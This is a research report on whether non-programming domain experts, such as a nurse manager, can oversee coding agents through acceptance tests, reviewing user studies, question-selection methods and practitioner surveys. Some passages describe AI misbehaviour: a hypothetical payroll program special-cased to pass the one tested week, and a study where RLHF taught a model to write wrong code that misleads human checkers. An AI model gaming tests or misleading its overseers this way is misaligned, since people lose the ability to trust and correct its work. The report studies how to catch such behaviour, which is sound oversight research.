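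The students in the 2007 experiment had to work out what software should do by reading tables that somebody else had written. That is the coding agent's role under the proposal, so the results are a reason to think that examples help a builder, but they do not show whether a nurse manager could write them. Domain experts may also find such tables hard to read. The students were in their final year of computer science and had learned about Fit tables a week earlier, yet some still had trouble at first and had to look up how the tables worked. A domain expert would have the advantage of knowing the subject, and might find Gherkin's sentences easier than some of Fit's tables.

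### Checking figures against known rules

Domain experts probably do best when they know the rules and have the figures in front of them. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a workbook covering payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection. Thirteen professionals, eight of them accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students tried to correct the errors. Written instructions gave some of the company's rules, for example that only employees with code B or C could receive overtime pay.

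The professionals corrected 72 percent of the errors and the students 58 percent. For entries that broke a company rule, such as overtime for someone who was not eligible, the figures were 85 and 65 percent. That is good performance on the kind of error a nurse manager would look for in a drafted scenario. But if an agent drafted scenarios with four wrong results, and the manager had an independent 85 percent chance of noticing each, she would catch all four only about half the time.

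Some simple errors got past most of the professionals. One formula was supposed to warn when expenses exceeded 70,000, but it contained 7,000, even though a note on the spreadsheet gave the correct figure. Only 38 percent of the professionals corrected the formula, compared with 58 percent of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell twice, for an average of roughly 12 to 14 seconds each time. Bishop and McDaid suggest that they may have understood the logic so easily that they did not check the number. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake with a scenario that expects a cappuccino to cost 7.28 euros instead of 4.28, because the sentence around the number reads normally.

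Additional readers would catch more errors, but still not all of them. Bishop and McDaid pooled the corrections from every possible group of three students and found that a group would have corrected 81 percent of the errors on average. If every error had been equally easy to find and the students had missed them independently, three people who each had a 58 percent success rate would have corrected about 93 percent. The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors.

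The participants' task was easier than overseeing an agent in two ways. They could see and click on every formula, whereas the domain expert sees none of the agent's code. They also knew that the workbook contained errors, because they had been asked to find them, while a nurse manager who receives twenty drafted scenarios does not know whether any are wrong. On the other hand, scenarios are shorter than a workbook, and she would know her ward's rules better than participants could know those of an invented company.

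### Noticing what is missing

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten professionals in marketing, sales and business development who had no professional experience in programming or data science. An AI model had analysed 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for a hypothetical television company. The participants read plain-language explanations of its methods and results but did not see the code. Virk and Liu checked the explanations by hand to make sure they described the code faithfully.

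Each of the eight analyses had at least one flaw that Virk and Liu had identified. The conditions were meant to make participants suspicious. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some could be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words, and the three who performed best received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

Participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of them, and nobody noticed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain this. In one task, the AI looked for causes of sudden sales peaks and left out holidays. Most participants did not object, although seasonal sales are basic marketing knowledge.

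Participants noticed faulty statements more often than omissions. When the AI was asked to add new variables that might help predict sales, nobody named the ones Virk and Liu thought it should have included. This is perhaps the most worrying result for acceptance tests, because a specification gap is also an omission, in which no test describes some behaviour that matters to the user. The nurse manager can check the 1,380 dollars in a scenario the agent has drafted, but if it drafts none about a nurse who works three 12-hour days, she has to notice the omission herself.

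Psychologists had seen this tendency long before. In the experiments reported in *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation* (1978), one group of experienced mechanics saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, grouped under seven main headings, the last of which was "all other problems". They estimated how many of 100 failures belonged under each heading. Another group did the same with three of the headings removed. Somebody alert to the gaps would have moved those failures to "all other problems", but the paper reports that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". The mechanics knew about cars but lacked a prompt to think of the causes that the diagram did not show.

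Virk and Liu then tried to improve the explanations. Eighteen new participants each judged four analyses set out in clearly separated steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. One fairly obvious flaw was that the AI had tried only a price of 1,000 dollars when it should have looked for the best price between 800 and 1,200. Five of 10 people had caught this in the original format, compared with 8 of 9 with separated steps and 4 of 9 with alternatives added. These numbers are too small to settle much. Even if formatting had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 5 of 10 and 8 of 9 would appear by chance about 14 percent of the time. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the layout was not the only change.

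On four of the eight tasks, the people who saw the alternatives found by far the most flaws, even though the flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu think seeing other options may have prompted people to think harder, but they call this early evidence. On three other tasks, where the alternatives were technical and the flaws simpler, people did better without the alternatives.

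The participants judged explanations of data analysis, with terms such as "mean squared error", which are much less concrete than an acceptance test about a nurse's pay. Some participants asked for more concrete material, and one chief marketing officer complained that the results came without data or illustration and that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The study therefore does not show that experts cannot tell whether a payslip is right. The participants' difficulty with omissions seems more likely to carry over to acceptance tests, since it appeared even where the missing item was ordinary marketing knowledge, and the mechanics had a similar difficulty in their own trade.

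The finding is most relevant when the agent drafts the scenarios and the expert only approves them. *Empowering Agile-Based Generative Software Development through Human-AI Teamwork* (2024) describes one such system, AgileGen. A user types a one-line request, such as a website that picks a student at random to answer a question. AgileGen drafts scenarios in Gherkin, translates them into ordinary sentences, and lets the user confirm, change, delete or add to them before it writes any code. The user doesn't have to learn Gherkin, but starts from a list they didn't write. A nurse manager could partly guard against this by writing down the awkward weeks she remembers before she opens the draft. None of these experiments tested that precaution, though it would take little effort.

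Experts reviewing scenarios may also object to ones that are correct. Some objections from Virk and Liu's participants were wrong. One manager argued that the AI should have set aside more data for testing its model than for training it, the reverse of usual practice. A mistaken objection does no harm in a survey, but an expert who "corrects" a scenario that was already right instructs the agent to build the mistake into the software.

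### Confidence after the checks pass

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what people do when an agent's program has already passed its tests. All 36 participants could program in Python at a basic level or above, so they were not the non-programming domain experts this report considers. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, and the program had to pass a set of hidden checks before they could hand it over. In two of the six tasks, the agent's program contained a defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

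Participants repaired the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 percent. They had not simply accepted the pass and moved on. In 65 of the attempts they made some further check, and Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the supplied ones | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
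| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired the other two defects without following this route. More attempts failed at choosing a relevant check than at any other step. In 23 attempts, people only ran an example they already had, or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five others, a result on the screen exposed the defect, but participants did not understand what it meant.

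In one task, the agent's program was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. That check requires no knowledge of Python. A bookkeeper could read it if it were written as a scenario, and might well think of it. Participants repaired this defect in 75 percent of attempts, compared with 8 percent for the hardest task.

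Programming skill was associated with success. Self-described beginners repaired 17 percent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience of using AI agents had no association with success. The beginners' result is weak evidence that non-programmers would catch almost nothing, because it comes from only six people, with two successes in twelve attempts. The tasks also did not come from the participants' own work, so the results do not show whether domain knowledge, such as a payroll clerk's knowledge of refunds, can make up for not knowing how to program.

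Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had removed the defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts in which the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Of the sixteen people who caught one of their two hidden defects and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

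A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects when the checks had failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a task with a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, agents whose work nearly always passes every check will make their users less watchful.

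Participants improved with practice, repairing 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the later tasks, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better. After the first three tasks, the researchers had shown them which of their programs were wrong. One participant, who had expected all three to be right, reported checking more thoroughly after learning that one had failed. A domain expert who sees only pass reports would not get this feedback until a fault caused an error in use, such as a wrong payslip sent to a nurse.

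## Experiments in which software picks the cases for people to judge

People are better at judging a case they are shown than at noticing that one is missing, so several research groups have had software find the cases and asked people only for the answers. A model writes several programs for the same request. The software runs them on many inputs to find a distinguishing input, one on which the programs give different results. The expert supplies the right result for that input, the software discards every program that gave a different one, and the search repeats with the remaining programs. Each answer can also be kept as an acceptance test.

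Comparing programs in this way is easy for a computer, but people often skip it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 Python users five AI-written programs for finding the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text. If two pairs tied, the program was supposed to return the one that comes first in the alphabet. Three participants accepted a program that broke ties wrongly. Two of them had run only that program and did not notice that other programs returned something different for the same text.

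Having the agent ask the expert about anything the request left open would be simpler than comparing programs, but the agent would have to notice the ambiguity first. On *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, models that were good at writing code were not necessarily good at clarifying what the user wanted. Comparing programs can reveal an ambiguity the model hasn't noticed, because if the model reads the request differently in two attempts, the resulting programs will give different results on some input.

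### Four pay programs and two questions

Suppose a model has written four payroll programs, and all pass the original scenario by paying 1,380 dollars for four 8-hour days and one 12-hour day. The first uses the weekly overtime rule, and the second uses the daily one. The third calculates both amounts and pays the larger. The fourth checks for the tested week, pays 1,380 dollars for it, and pays the ordinary rate for every hour of any other week. The nurse manager has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of 25 percent.

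| Week | Weekly | Daily | Larger of the two | Special-cased | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 8-hour days | $720 | $720 | $720 | $720 | 0 bits |
| Five 12-hour days | $2,100 | $2,100 | $2,100 | $1,800 | 0.81 bits |
| Three 12-hour days | $1,080 | $1,260 | $1,260 | $1,080 | 1 bit |
| Six 8-hour days | $1,560 | $1,440 | $1,560 | $1,440 | 1 bit |
| Four 12-hour days | $1,560 | $1,680 | $1,680 | $1,440 | 1.5 bits |

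The last column measures how much the manager's answer should reduce the uncertainty about which program is right. The usual measure of that uncertainty is entropy:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of each program. Four equally likely programs have an entropy of 2 bits, two equally likely programs have 1 bit, and a single certain program has 0. The expected information of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. The rule is to ask about the input with the highest expected information.

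For four 12-hour days, the answer has a 50 percent chance of being 1,680 dollars, which would leave two possible programs and 1 bit of uncertainty. An answer of 1,560 or 1,440 would leave only one program. The expected information is therefore 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits. No other week can give more, because the third program always calculates the same pay as the first or the second, so the four programs never produce more than three different amounts.

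If the manager answers 1,680, the daily program and the larger-of-the-two program are left. They differ on six 8-hour days, for which the daily program pays 1,440 dollars and the other pays 1,560. Once the manager answers that case, two answers have identified one program out of four and exposed the special-casing. The special-cased program fails because the software chose the questions after the model wrote the programs, so they worked as held-out tests.

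The number of questions grows slowly with the number of programs. If every answer halves the field, ten answers reduce 1,000 programs to one. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, prove a more general bound. Suppose the right program starts with probability p, which is at most one half, and every answer is certain to carry at least γ bits. Some program will then hold more than half of the probability after at most this many questions:

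⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

In the pay example, p is 1/4 and the most likely answer to either question has probability 1/2, so γ is 1 and the bound is two questions. The formula does not include the desired error rate. Random testing needs about 300 correct weekly payslips to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A computer could run all the candidate programs on those 300 weeks and ask the manager only about a few on which the programs disagree.

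The saving depends on the starting probabilities. According to the same proof, the procedure ends with a wrong program exactly when that program started out more likely than the right one and gave the right result on every question asked. Chan and Cotterell take these probabilities from a language model and find that its poor estimates limit their method's accuracy. The method was still up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model that chose its own questions, and it needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. In those tests, the target program itself supplied the answers, so they were always correct.

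### How well people answer

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tried the method on people who could not have read the programs, which were database queries in SQL, a language for retrieving information from tables. The 11 participants were university students without computer science degrees who had never used SQL. They worked on 240 requests from the public collection SPIDER, such as finding the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog.

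For each request, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex produced thousands of queries. The researchers grouped those that behaved alike, kept the 16 most frequent groups, and used their frequencies as starting probabilities. To create each question, their software generated large random databases, kept the most informative one, and deleted records until it was small enough for a person to understand. Participants saw databases with about eight records on average. They chose the result they thought was right from up to six options or picked "none of the above", and answered at most three questions per request.

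The request about cats and dogs shows why a small database can be enough. One plausible but wrong query returns every first name shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. An expert reading the code could easily overlook the mistake. But if Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither Alice has both.

The table gives the percentage of requests for which each source had the right query:

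| Difficulty of request | Codex's first choice | After participants' answers | SPIDER's original experts | Right query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78 | 83 | 93 | 91 |
| Medium | 65 | 80 | 78 | 91 |
| Hard | 43 | 73 | 63 | 92 |
| Extra hard | 36 | 47 | 50 | 69 |
| All | 59 | 75 | 75 | 88 |

Today's models would do far better than Codex, so the first column is of historical interest only. People who knew no SQL improved the choice of SQL queries, most of all on hard requests, and that finding is still relevant. Their tie with the experts is less certain, because two of the researchers produced the answer key by answering the questions themselves, correcting 61 of the 240 expert queries in the process. The experts' score therefore reflects mainly the mistakes that this method could reveal, although SPIDER's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

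Participants chose the right option only 72 percent of the time. Some requests were ambiguous, such as one about the friends of Kyle in a school with two Kyles. Some questions needed tiring arithmetic, and a few databases made no sense, with ages that did not match the birthdays. A nurse manager answering questions about her own ward might do better because she would know what she meant by the request. But she would be working alone, whereas an average of 2.5 people answered questions about each SPIDER request. When the method used only one randomly chosen participant's answers, it found the right query for 67 percent of requests instead of 75.

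If the software discards every program that disagrees with an answer, one mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the right program. Zhong and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to lower the probability of programs that disagreed with an answer. Suppose the nurse manager is right 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the wrong amounts at random. After she answers 1,680 dollars for the four 12-hour days and 1,560 for the six 8-hour days, the larger-of-the-two program has a probability of 85 percent, the daily program 9 percent, the weekly one 5 percent and the special-cased one less than 1 percent. One or two more questions could then confirm or reverse the choice.

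The form of the question also matters. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested a tool called TiCoder on 15 programmers from industry and academia. For each of three short tasks, the programmers had to find the one correct program among five. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty ones. In one condition, the programmers saw all five programs. In the other two, they first answered questions about two tests, and the tool removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

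Participants who saw all five programs succeeded 40 percent of the time. Those who judged whether a proposed result was right succeeded 84 percent of the time. Those who had to supply the result themselves succeeded 64 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than having no questions. In one test, the task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everybody who saw the proposed answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer gave 3.

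This suggests that experts should judge proposed results where possible, although a yes-or-no question can provide less information. Asking "Should four 12-hour days pay 1,680 dollars?" splits the four pay programs into two pairs and provides 1 bit, while asking for the amount provides 1.5 bits. People may also approve a plausible mistake when judging. In one TiCoder task, both proposed results were wrong and every participant who judged them rejected them, but Fakhoury and colleagues doubt that people would always have caught a proposed answer of 3 for the missing number. Offering several amounts to choose from, as Zhong and colleagues did, may be a good compromise.

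Once their answers had ruled out some of the programs, TiCoder's participants could read the remaining ones and run their own tests. Domain experts who do not program could not do this, so they would have to keep answering questions until all the remaining programs behaved the same way.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on several hundred standard programming problems, with a correct program answering its questions in place of a user. On one set, a single answer raised GPT-4's success rate from 67 to 82 percent. These figures don't reflect current models, and they are an upper limit on what real users could achieve, because the program made no mistakes.

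### Asking about rules

The software can also ask about a rule directly. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about a program's general behaviour. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record?

Two such questions would separate all four pay programs. The first is how to pay hours beyond 8 in a day when the week totals 40 or less. The second is how to pay hours beyond 40 in a week when no day is longer than 8. If the nurse manager answers "time and a half" to the first and "ordinary rate" to the second, that means the daily rule, and the reverse means the weekly rule. "Time and a half" for both points to the program that uses the larger of the two, and "ordinary rate" for both points to the special-cased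 one. The nurse manager could answer both questions without doing any arithmetic.

Eighteen computing students answered 88.5 percent of Socrates's questions correctly, compared with 64.1 percent when asked for the correct output for a particular input. Most of that advantage came from tasks with photographs and nested data, where working out the output by hand is laborious. For tables, which are closest to payroll, the figures were 93.8 and 86.7 percent. Domain experts might also find general rules harder than these students did, since computing students practise that kind of thinking. Asking for a rule and then for one worked payslip would check both the expert's understanding and the program's arithmetic.

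Rules are also useful as tests. A property-based check states a rule that should hold for every input, such as "pay never falls when hours rise", and the computer tries it on thousands of generated cases without anyone having to work out the right pay for any of them.

This property catches the special-cased program, which pays 1,380 dollars for the tested week of 44 hours. If the nurse stays an hour longer on the last day, the program pays all 45 hours at the ordinary rate, or 1,350 dollars. Random weeks would almost never reveal this, because the program treats only one of about 678 billion weeks differently. The computer should start from the weeks in the accepted scenarios and change them slightly, because special-casing is easiest to find near the cases the agent has seen.

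But many wrong programs satisfy the property. Pay rises with hours under the weekly rule, the daily rule and the larger of the two, so the check cannot show which one a program uses. Some properties also sound obvious but are false. If a hospital deducts an unpaid half-hour break from every shift longer than six hours, a nurse who works six and a quarter hours earns less than one who works six. An expert who forgets about breaks and approves the property has told the agent to calculate pay incorrectly.

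Models can draft properties for people to approve, though older ones did so poorly. Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Breaking the Myth*, trained a small model to write conditions that a function's result must meet. Its conditions were correct for 43 percent of functions from real Java projects and caught about 11 percent of the bugs, comparable to much larger models of the time. They also describe an earlier method's condition, which was too weak because it required a web page's pop-up label to contain the user's text but didn't require the program to convert characters such as "<", which can break the page. Such a condition would probably look fine to a domain expert.

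### Questions from planted faults

Mutation testing can supply questions for the expert even when there is only one program. It makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small planted fault. If a mutant passes every acceptance test, the testing software can look for an input on which the mutant and the original give different results, and the expert can judge which is right.

A typical change, described on the ploeh blog in February 2026, replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The shop's discount program behaved as if it had this fault, and a row in the Fit table for a purchase of exactly 1,000 dollars revealed it. If the shopkeeper had left that row out, the case-picking software could have found the same purchase and asked the shopkeeper what discount should apply.

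Some mutants produce no question because the change has no effect. Paying overtime "from 40 hours" instead of "beyond 40 hours" changes no payslip, because a nurse who works exactly 40 hours has no extra hours to be paid for. Computing time is another drawback. According to the blog post, a large program can contain thousands of comparisons, and the tool has to rerun the tests for each change. The expert doesn't have to spend that time, but could still face a long list of questions about mutants that passed every test.

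Evidence that people can answer such questions is indirect. When Zhong and colleagues searched for databases, they included altered versions of the candidate queries, such as one with a filter removed, to ensure that every part of a query affected the result and participants would not find the examples baffling. Some of the questions were therefore chosen partly to distinguish a query from its altered versions. Participants' overall accuracy was 72 percent, but the researchers did not report a separate figure for those questions.

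### When all the candidates are wrong

Comparing candidate programs cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share. If the four pay programs all ignore the extra pay for night shifts, that mistake will never make them disagree about a week's pay, so it will never lead the software to ask about one. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, 12 percent of requests had no correct candidate, as did 31 percent of the extra-hard ones. Barnaby and colleagues report that Socrates found the right program in all 157 of its test tasks, but they had made sure that the right program was always among the candidates, and the simulated user always answered correctly.

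Mutants help only if the shared mistake is small. If a program has no rule for night-shift pay, changing one number or symbol will not add one. Generating candidates with several different models might help more, since the candidates may not all leave out the same thing.

An expert can sometimes catch a shared mistake by chance, while answering a question about something else. One SPIDER request was for the recording company that was founded first, but the database gave only the founding years of orchestras. The experts' query returned the company of the oldest orchestra. Participants had no option for saying that the database could not answer the question, but one reported it in a comment box. A nurse manager who sees a week with two night shifts might likewise reject every amount offered, but the software would have to let her do so and then act on her objection.

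Agreement among programs can also cause software to stop presenting cases for judgment too early. *Semantic Voting* (2026) describes a method that runs candidate programs on varied inputs and chooses one by consensus, with no person involved. This may remove careless slips, but most of the candidates might use the weekly overtime rule only because it is common in the model's training text, and the nurse manager's hospital may use the daily rule.

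Training can also make wrong programs harder to distinguish from right ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for work that people approve of, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers used the two simplest tests for each problem as a stand-in for human approval. They rewarded a small code-writing model whenever its program passed both.

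Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They approved 29.6 percent of the wrong programs that the model wrote before its training and 47.9 percent of those it wrote afterwards, although the training had hardly improved its ability to solve the problems. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the increase. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test that a student wrote, while those from after it could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even though the model had never been given those tests.

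The model was tiny by current standards, and the students chose their own tests, so the experiment does not show how well software-chosen questions would have worked. Such questions would probably have worked better, because software can search for unusual inputs that people do not think of. But the methods in this section also favour inputs simple enough for a person to judge, and the model had been trained to get simple inputs right. If right and wrong programs differ only on complicated inputs, the expert has to answer complicated questions, which people often get wrong.

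Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for passing a problem's full set of tests, 34 on average. Its programs were then correct more often, and its wrong programs misled people far less. A domain expert can't control how a company trained the model behind a coding agent, but can choose where the rival programs come from. If the agent that built the payroll program also writes the rivals and picks the questions, its blind spots will limit what the nurse manager is asked.

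## Surveys and practitioners' accounts of who writes and reads acceptance tests

People in an experiment write or judge tests because a researcher has asked them to, but at work they have other things to do. Software teams have invited domain experts to write or at least read acceptance tests for more than twenty years, and several surveys and case studies record how the experts responded. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who built the software, and most of it predates coding agents.

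### Who defines the criteria

The largest of the surveys dates from 2020. A consultant who had written a book on specifying software by example ten years earlier put questions to followers on social media and to mailing lists and forums about the technique. Of the 514 people who replied, 339 used examples as acceptance criteria. Respondents named the following people as primarily responsible for defining the criteria:

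| Who defines the acceptance criteria | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Delivery team together with business representatives | 47% |
| Product owners or business analysts in the delivery team | 26% |
| Delivery team without business representatives | 10% |
| Customers or business representatives outside the team | 6% |
| Developers | 6% |
| Testers | 4% |
| User-experience designers | 1% |

A nurse manager working alone with a coding agent would belong in the 6 percent. The 47 percent is encouraging because it suggests that business people will discuss examples if somebody organises the conversation, but programmers and testers took part in those conversations too.

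The survey also covered how business representatives dealt with the examples. They helped define the examples in 40 percent of cases, reviewed what others had written in 31 percent, and mostly did not care about the examples in 26 percent. Only 4 percent of respondents had business representatives who just read the test results.

Of the people who used examples, 29 percent did not automate them, so they benefited from the discussion but had no test results to read. Where teams did automate, developers did the work in 48 percent of cases and testers in 31 percent. In the rest, other technical staff did it or the delivery team shared it.

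Among teams that automated their examples, 26 percent said users almost never had problems, compared with 13 percent of those that used examples without automating them. The survey's author warns that this is a correlation and may reflect teams that take quality seriously in general. People who used examples were also more likely to do exploratory testing, in which a tester tries out the software without a script (81 percent, against 73 percent of all respondents). An expert who relies only on the pass report gives up exploratory testing, so these teams' good results only weakly support oversight through acceptance tests alone, even if respondents judged their own products fairly.

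The author also warns that the sample over-represents teams that use the technique and that none of the figures describe the software industry. For teams that do use examples, though, the author expects the results to be accurate to within 4 or 5 percentage points. That is roughly the margin for a random sample of this size, but people who follow a subject online and choose to answer a survey about it are not a random sample. Suppose 100 teams try the technique and business people take part in 30 of them. If 60 percent of those 30 teams still follow the mailing lists, but only 10 percent of the other 70 do, a survey of the lists would reach 18 teams where business people take part and 7 where they don't. It would put participation at 72 percent when the true figure is 30 percent, and collecting more responses in the same way would not correct the error.

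### Readable to whom

In *Maintaining Behaviour Driven Development Specifications*, Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou surveyed 75 practitioners in 26 countries, starting in July 2017. The benefit respondents chose most often (67 percent) was that specifications use business terms and so "can be easily understood by end users". Improved communication was second (61 percent).

Those figures reflect what software people believe about end users. Of the 44 respondents who gave their role, 20 were software engineers or architects, 10 were team leads, and most of the others were executives, consultants, analysts or quality staff. None described themselves as a customer or user. Binamungu and colleagues looked for respondents in BDD discussion groups and among contributors to BDD projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so they were unlikely to reach domain experts such as nurse managers.

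Some of the written comments contradict the most popular answer. One respondent said BDD did not succeed in being legible to colleagues outside software engineering. Another had used it for a couple of years and found that people who were not involved in testing were not interested in test cases, "no matter how easy-to-read they are". The comments do not show how common these problems are, but the second one distinguishes being able to understand test cases from wanting to read them, which the 67 percent figure does not. A nurse manager, for example, may understand a scenario about overtime and still never open the file.

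Islam (2024), in *On the Real World Practice of Behaviour Driven Development*, closely followed one team on a small project inside a large avionics company. The team had chosen to adopt BDD, and the product owner hoped it would "close the seams between the specification and the implementation". When asked who had discussed the examples and written the scenarios, the product owner named the development team, "so not really the customers". Most of the customers were not technical, and the team communicated with them almost entirely through drawings, many of them photographed from a whiteboard.

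The order of work also changed. The developer often could not picture a feature before building it, so he wrote its scenarios afterwards. A scenario written that way describes what the program does, whether or not anyone wanted it, so it is almost certain to pass. The team also found it hard to think of alternative cases. At one stage it had 57 features and 64 scenarios, with at least one scenario for each feature, so at least 50 features had only one. As deadlines approached, the team fell behind in updating the scenarios to match the program.

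Islam interviewed only three people, one of them a student on a work placement, and all were new to BDD. A more experienced team might have done better, though this one said BDD helped by forcing its members to talk about the requirements. Islam also found Gherkin in 0.34 percent of a random sample of public GitHub repositories. We can infer little about domain experts from this figure, because open-source projects seldom have a customer to write scenarios for.

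### Simpler sentences

If experts do not read scenarios, the wording might be the reason. *On the use of user interface specific domain Gherkin* (Alshammari, 2025) compares scenarios that describe buttons, links and text boxes with scenarios written in business terms. The 47 participants without a software background were 35 students and 12 professionals, such as pharmacists and lawyers. After about twelve minutes of training, each participant chose the best title for each of five scenarios from an online shop, then chose the missing last step for five others.

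| Average score out of 5 | Business terms | Buttons and screens |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a title | 3.57 | 3.79 |
| Choosing the missing step | 2.26 | 3.46 |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. But in the second part, people who had read about buttons chose among ordinary sentences, while those who had read business terms chose among step definitions. The lower score of the business-terms group may only mean that people who do not program find code hard to read. Neither group had to write a step or work out an expected result, so the higher score does not show that the people who had read about buttons could do either.

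The results for choosing titles are more informative. Participants without a software background chose the right title 74 percent of the time across both versions, compared with 92 percent for 47 participants who worked in software or had studied it. Scenarios are evidently not equally clear to everyone who can read English, though most participants understood the general idea of most of them.

Describing the screen can also weaken the test. One of the business scenarios deletes the cover image of a product category and then checks that the category has no cover image. In Alshammari's translation, the last step checks for a message that the image "was successfully deleted". A program that displayed the message but kept the image would pass the translated test. An equivalent payroll scenario would click "Calculate" and look for the words "Pay calculated".

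### Shore's objections and Martin's reply

James Shore coordinated the Fit acceptance-testing project for a while, helped to write one version of the tool and introduced it to consulting clients. In *The Problems With Acceptance Testing*, he explains why the enthusiasm faded. Customers were supposed to write the examples, but they "weren't interested in doing that". They often could not understand tests that other people had written, and did not trust them. Responsibility usually passed to testers, which in his view defeated the purpose.

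The other objection was that the tests became a burden to maintain once a team had a lot of them. Teams used the tools mostly for end-to-end tests of the whole system, which were slow and broke easily. Shore concluded that acceptance testing was not worth the effort and stopped recommending it.

Shore still valued customers and examples. The replacement was to keep business experts closely involved throughout and ask them for concrete examples only on particularly complex topics. Programmers decided whether to turn those examples into automated tests. As each piece of software was finished, a customer reviewed it with a programmer, who made any requested changes on the spot. Apparently, customers who would not write a table of expected results were willing to look at a working program and say what was wrong with it.

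Robert Martin, who had created FitNesse with colleagues, was appalled by the conclusion but did not dispute the facts. In *A.T. FAIL!*, Martin (2013) mocks the old hope that business people would write tests, since they have neither the time nor the inclination. He replies that businesses already pay quality-assurance departments to write test plans, which specify the steps and expected results precisely enough for a stranger to follow. People then carry out these plans by hand, which Martin calls "the most inefficient execution platform possible". He argues that businesses should put the same effort into automated tests and give them to the programmers before they start work.

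Martin blames bad design for how hard the tests were to maintain. Teams tied their tests to the screen, the part of a program that changes most, so moving a few buttons could break many tests. The same criticism would apply to scenarios worded like Alshammari's, which name a button or label in nearly every step.

Martin makes a good argument for automating test plans, but it does not show that domain experts can oversee software through acceptance tests. Quality-assurance testers are part of the business, but they are specialists in testing, and Shore complained about tests being handed to testers. Martin and Shore agree that the people who know the work best did not write the tests, but disagree about whether it is good enough for somebody else to write them. Both argue from their own experience with clients and colleagues, which may not be typical. Some customers have written tests, including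 those in the 2006 experiment by Melnik, Maurer and Chiasson, but they worked with an IT professional.

### What cheap AI labour changes

A coding agent can do much of the upkeep. If a screen changes and 200 step definitions stop working, the agent can repair them without taking a programmer away from other work. It can also look for duplicated scenarios, which 61 percent of Binamungu and colleagues' respondents said could make a specification hard to extend and change. One respondent had abandoned BDD because the code underneath the readable tests became "less and less readable". That matters less when an agent maintains the code, but anyone who later inspected the step definitions would still find them hard to read.

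Someone still has to decide what results the tests should require when the rules change. Suppose a hospital changes its overtime rule, leaving outdated amounts in 40 scenarios. The agent can recalculate them all in seconds, but it may misread the new rule and make the same mistake in both the program and the expected results. To catch that mistake, the nurse manager has to work out the pay herself. At five minutes per scenario, this takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, the same as it would have taken her in 2005.

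Participation is harder to settle, because Shore described three separate difficulties. First, customers did not want to write tests, but an agent that drafts scenarios from a conversation removes most of the writing. Second, they did not understand other people's tests, and an agent can help by explaining a scenario as often as the expert likes. Third, they did not trust tests written by others, and they would have to take an agent's tests on trust too.

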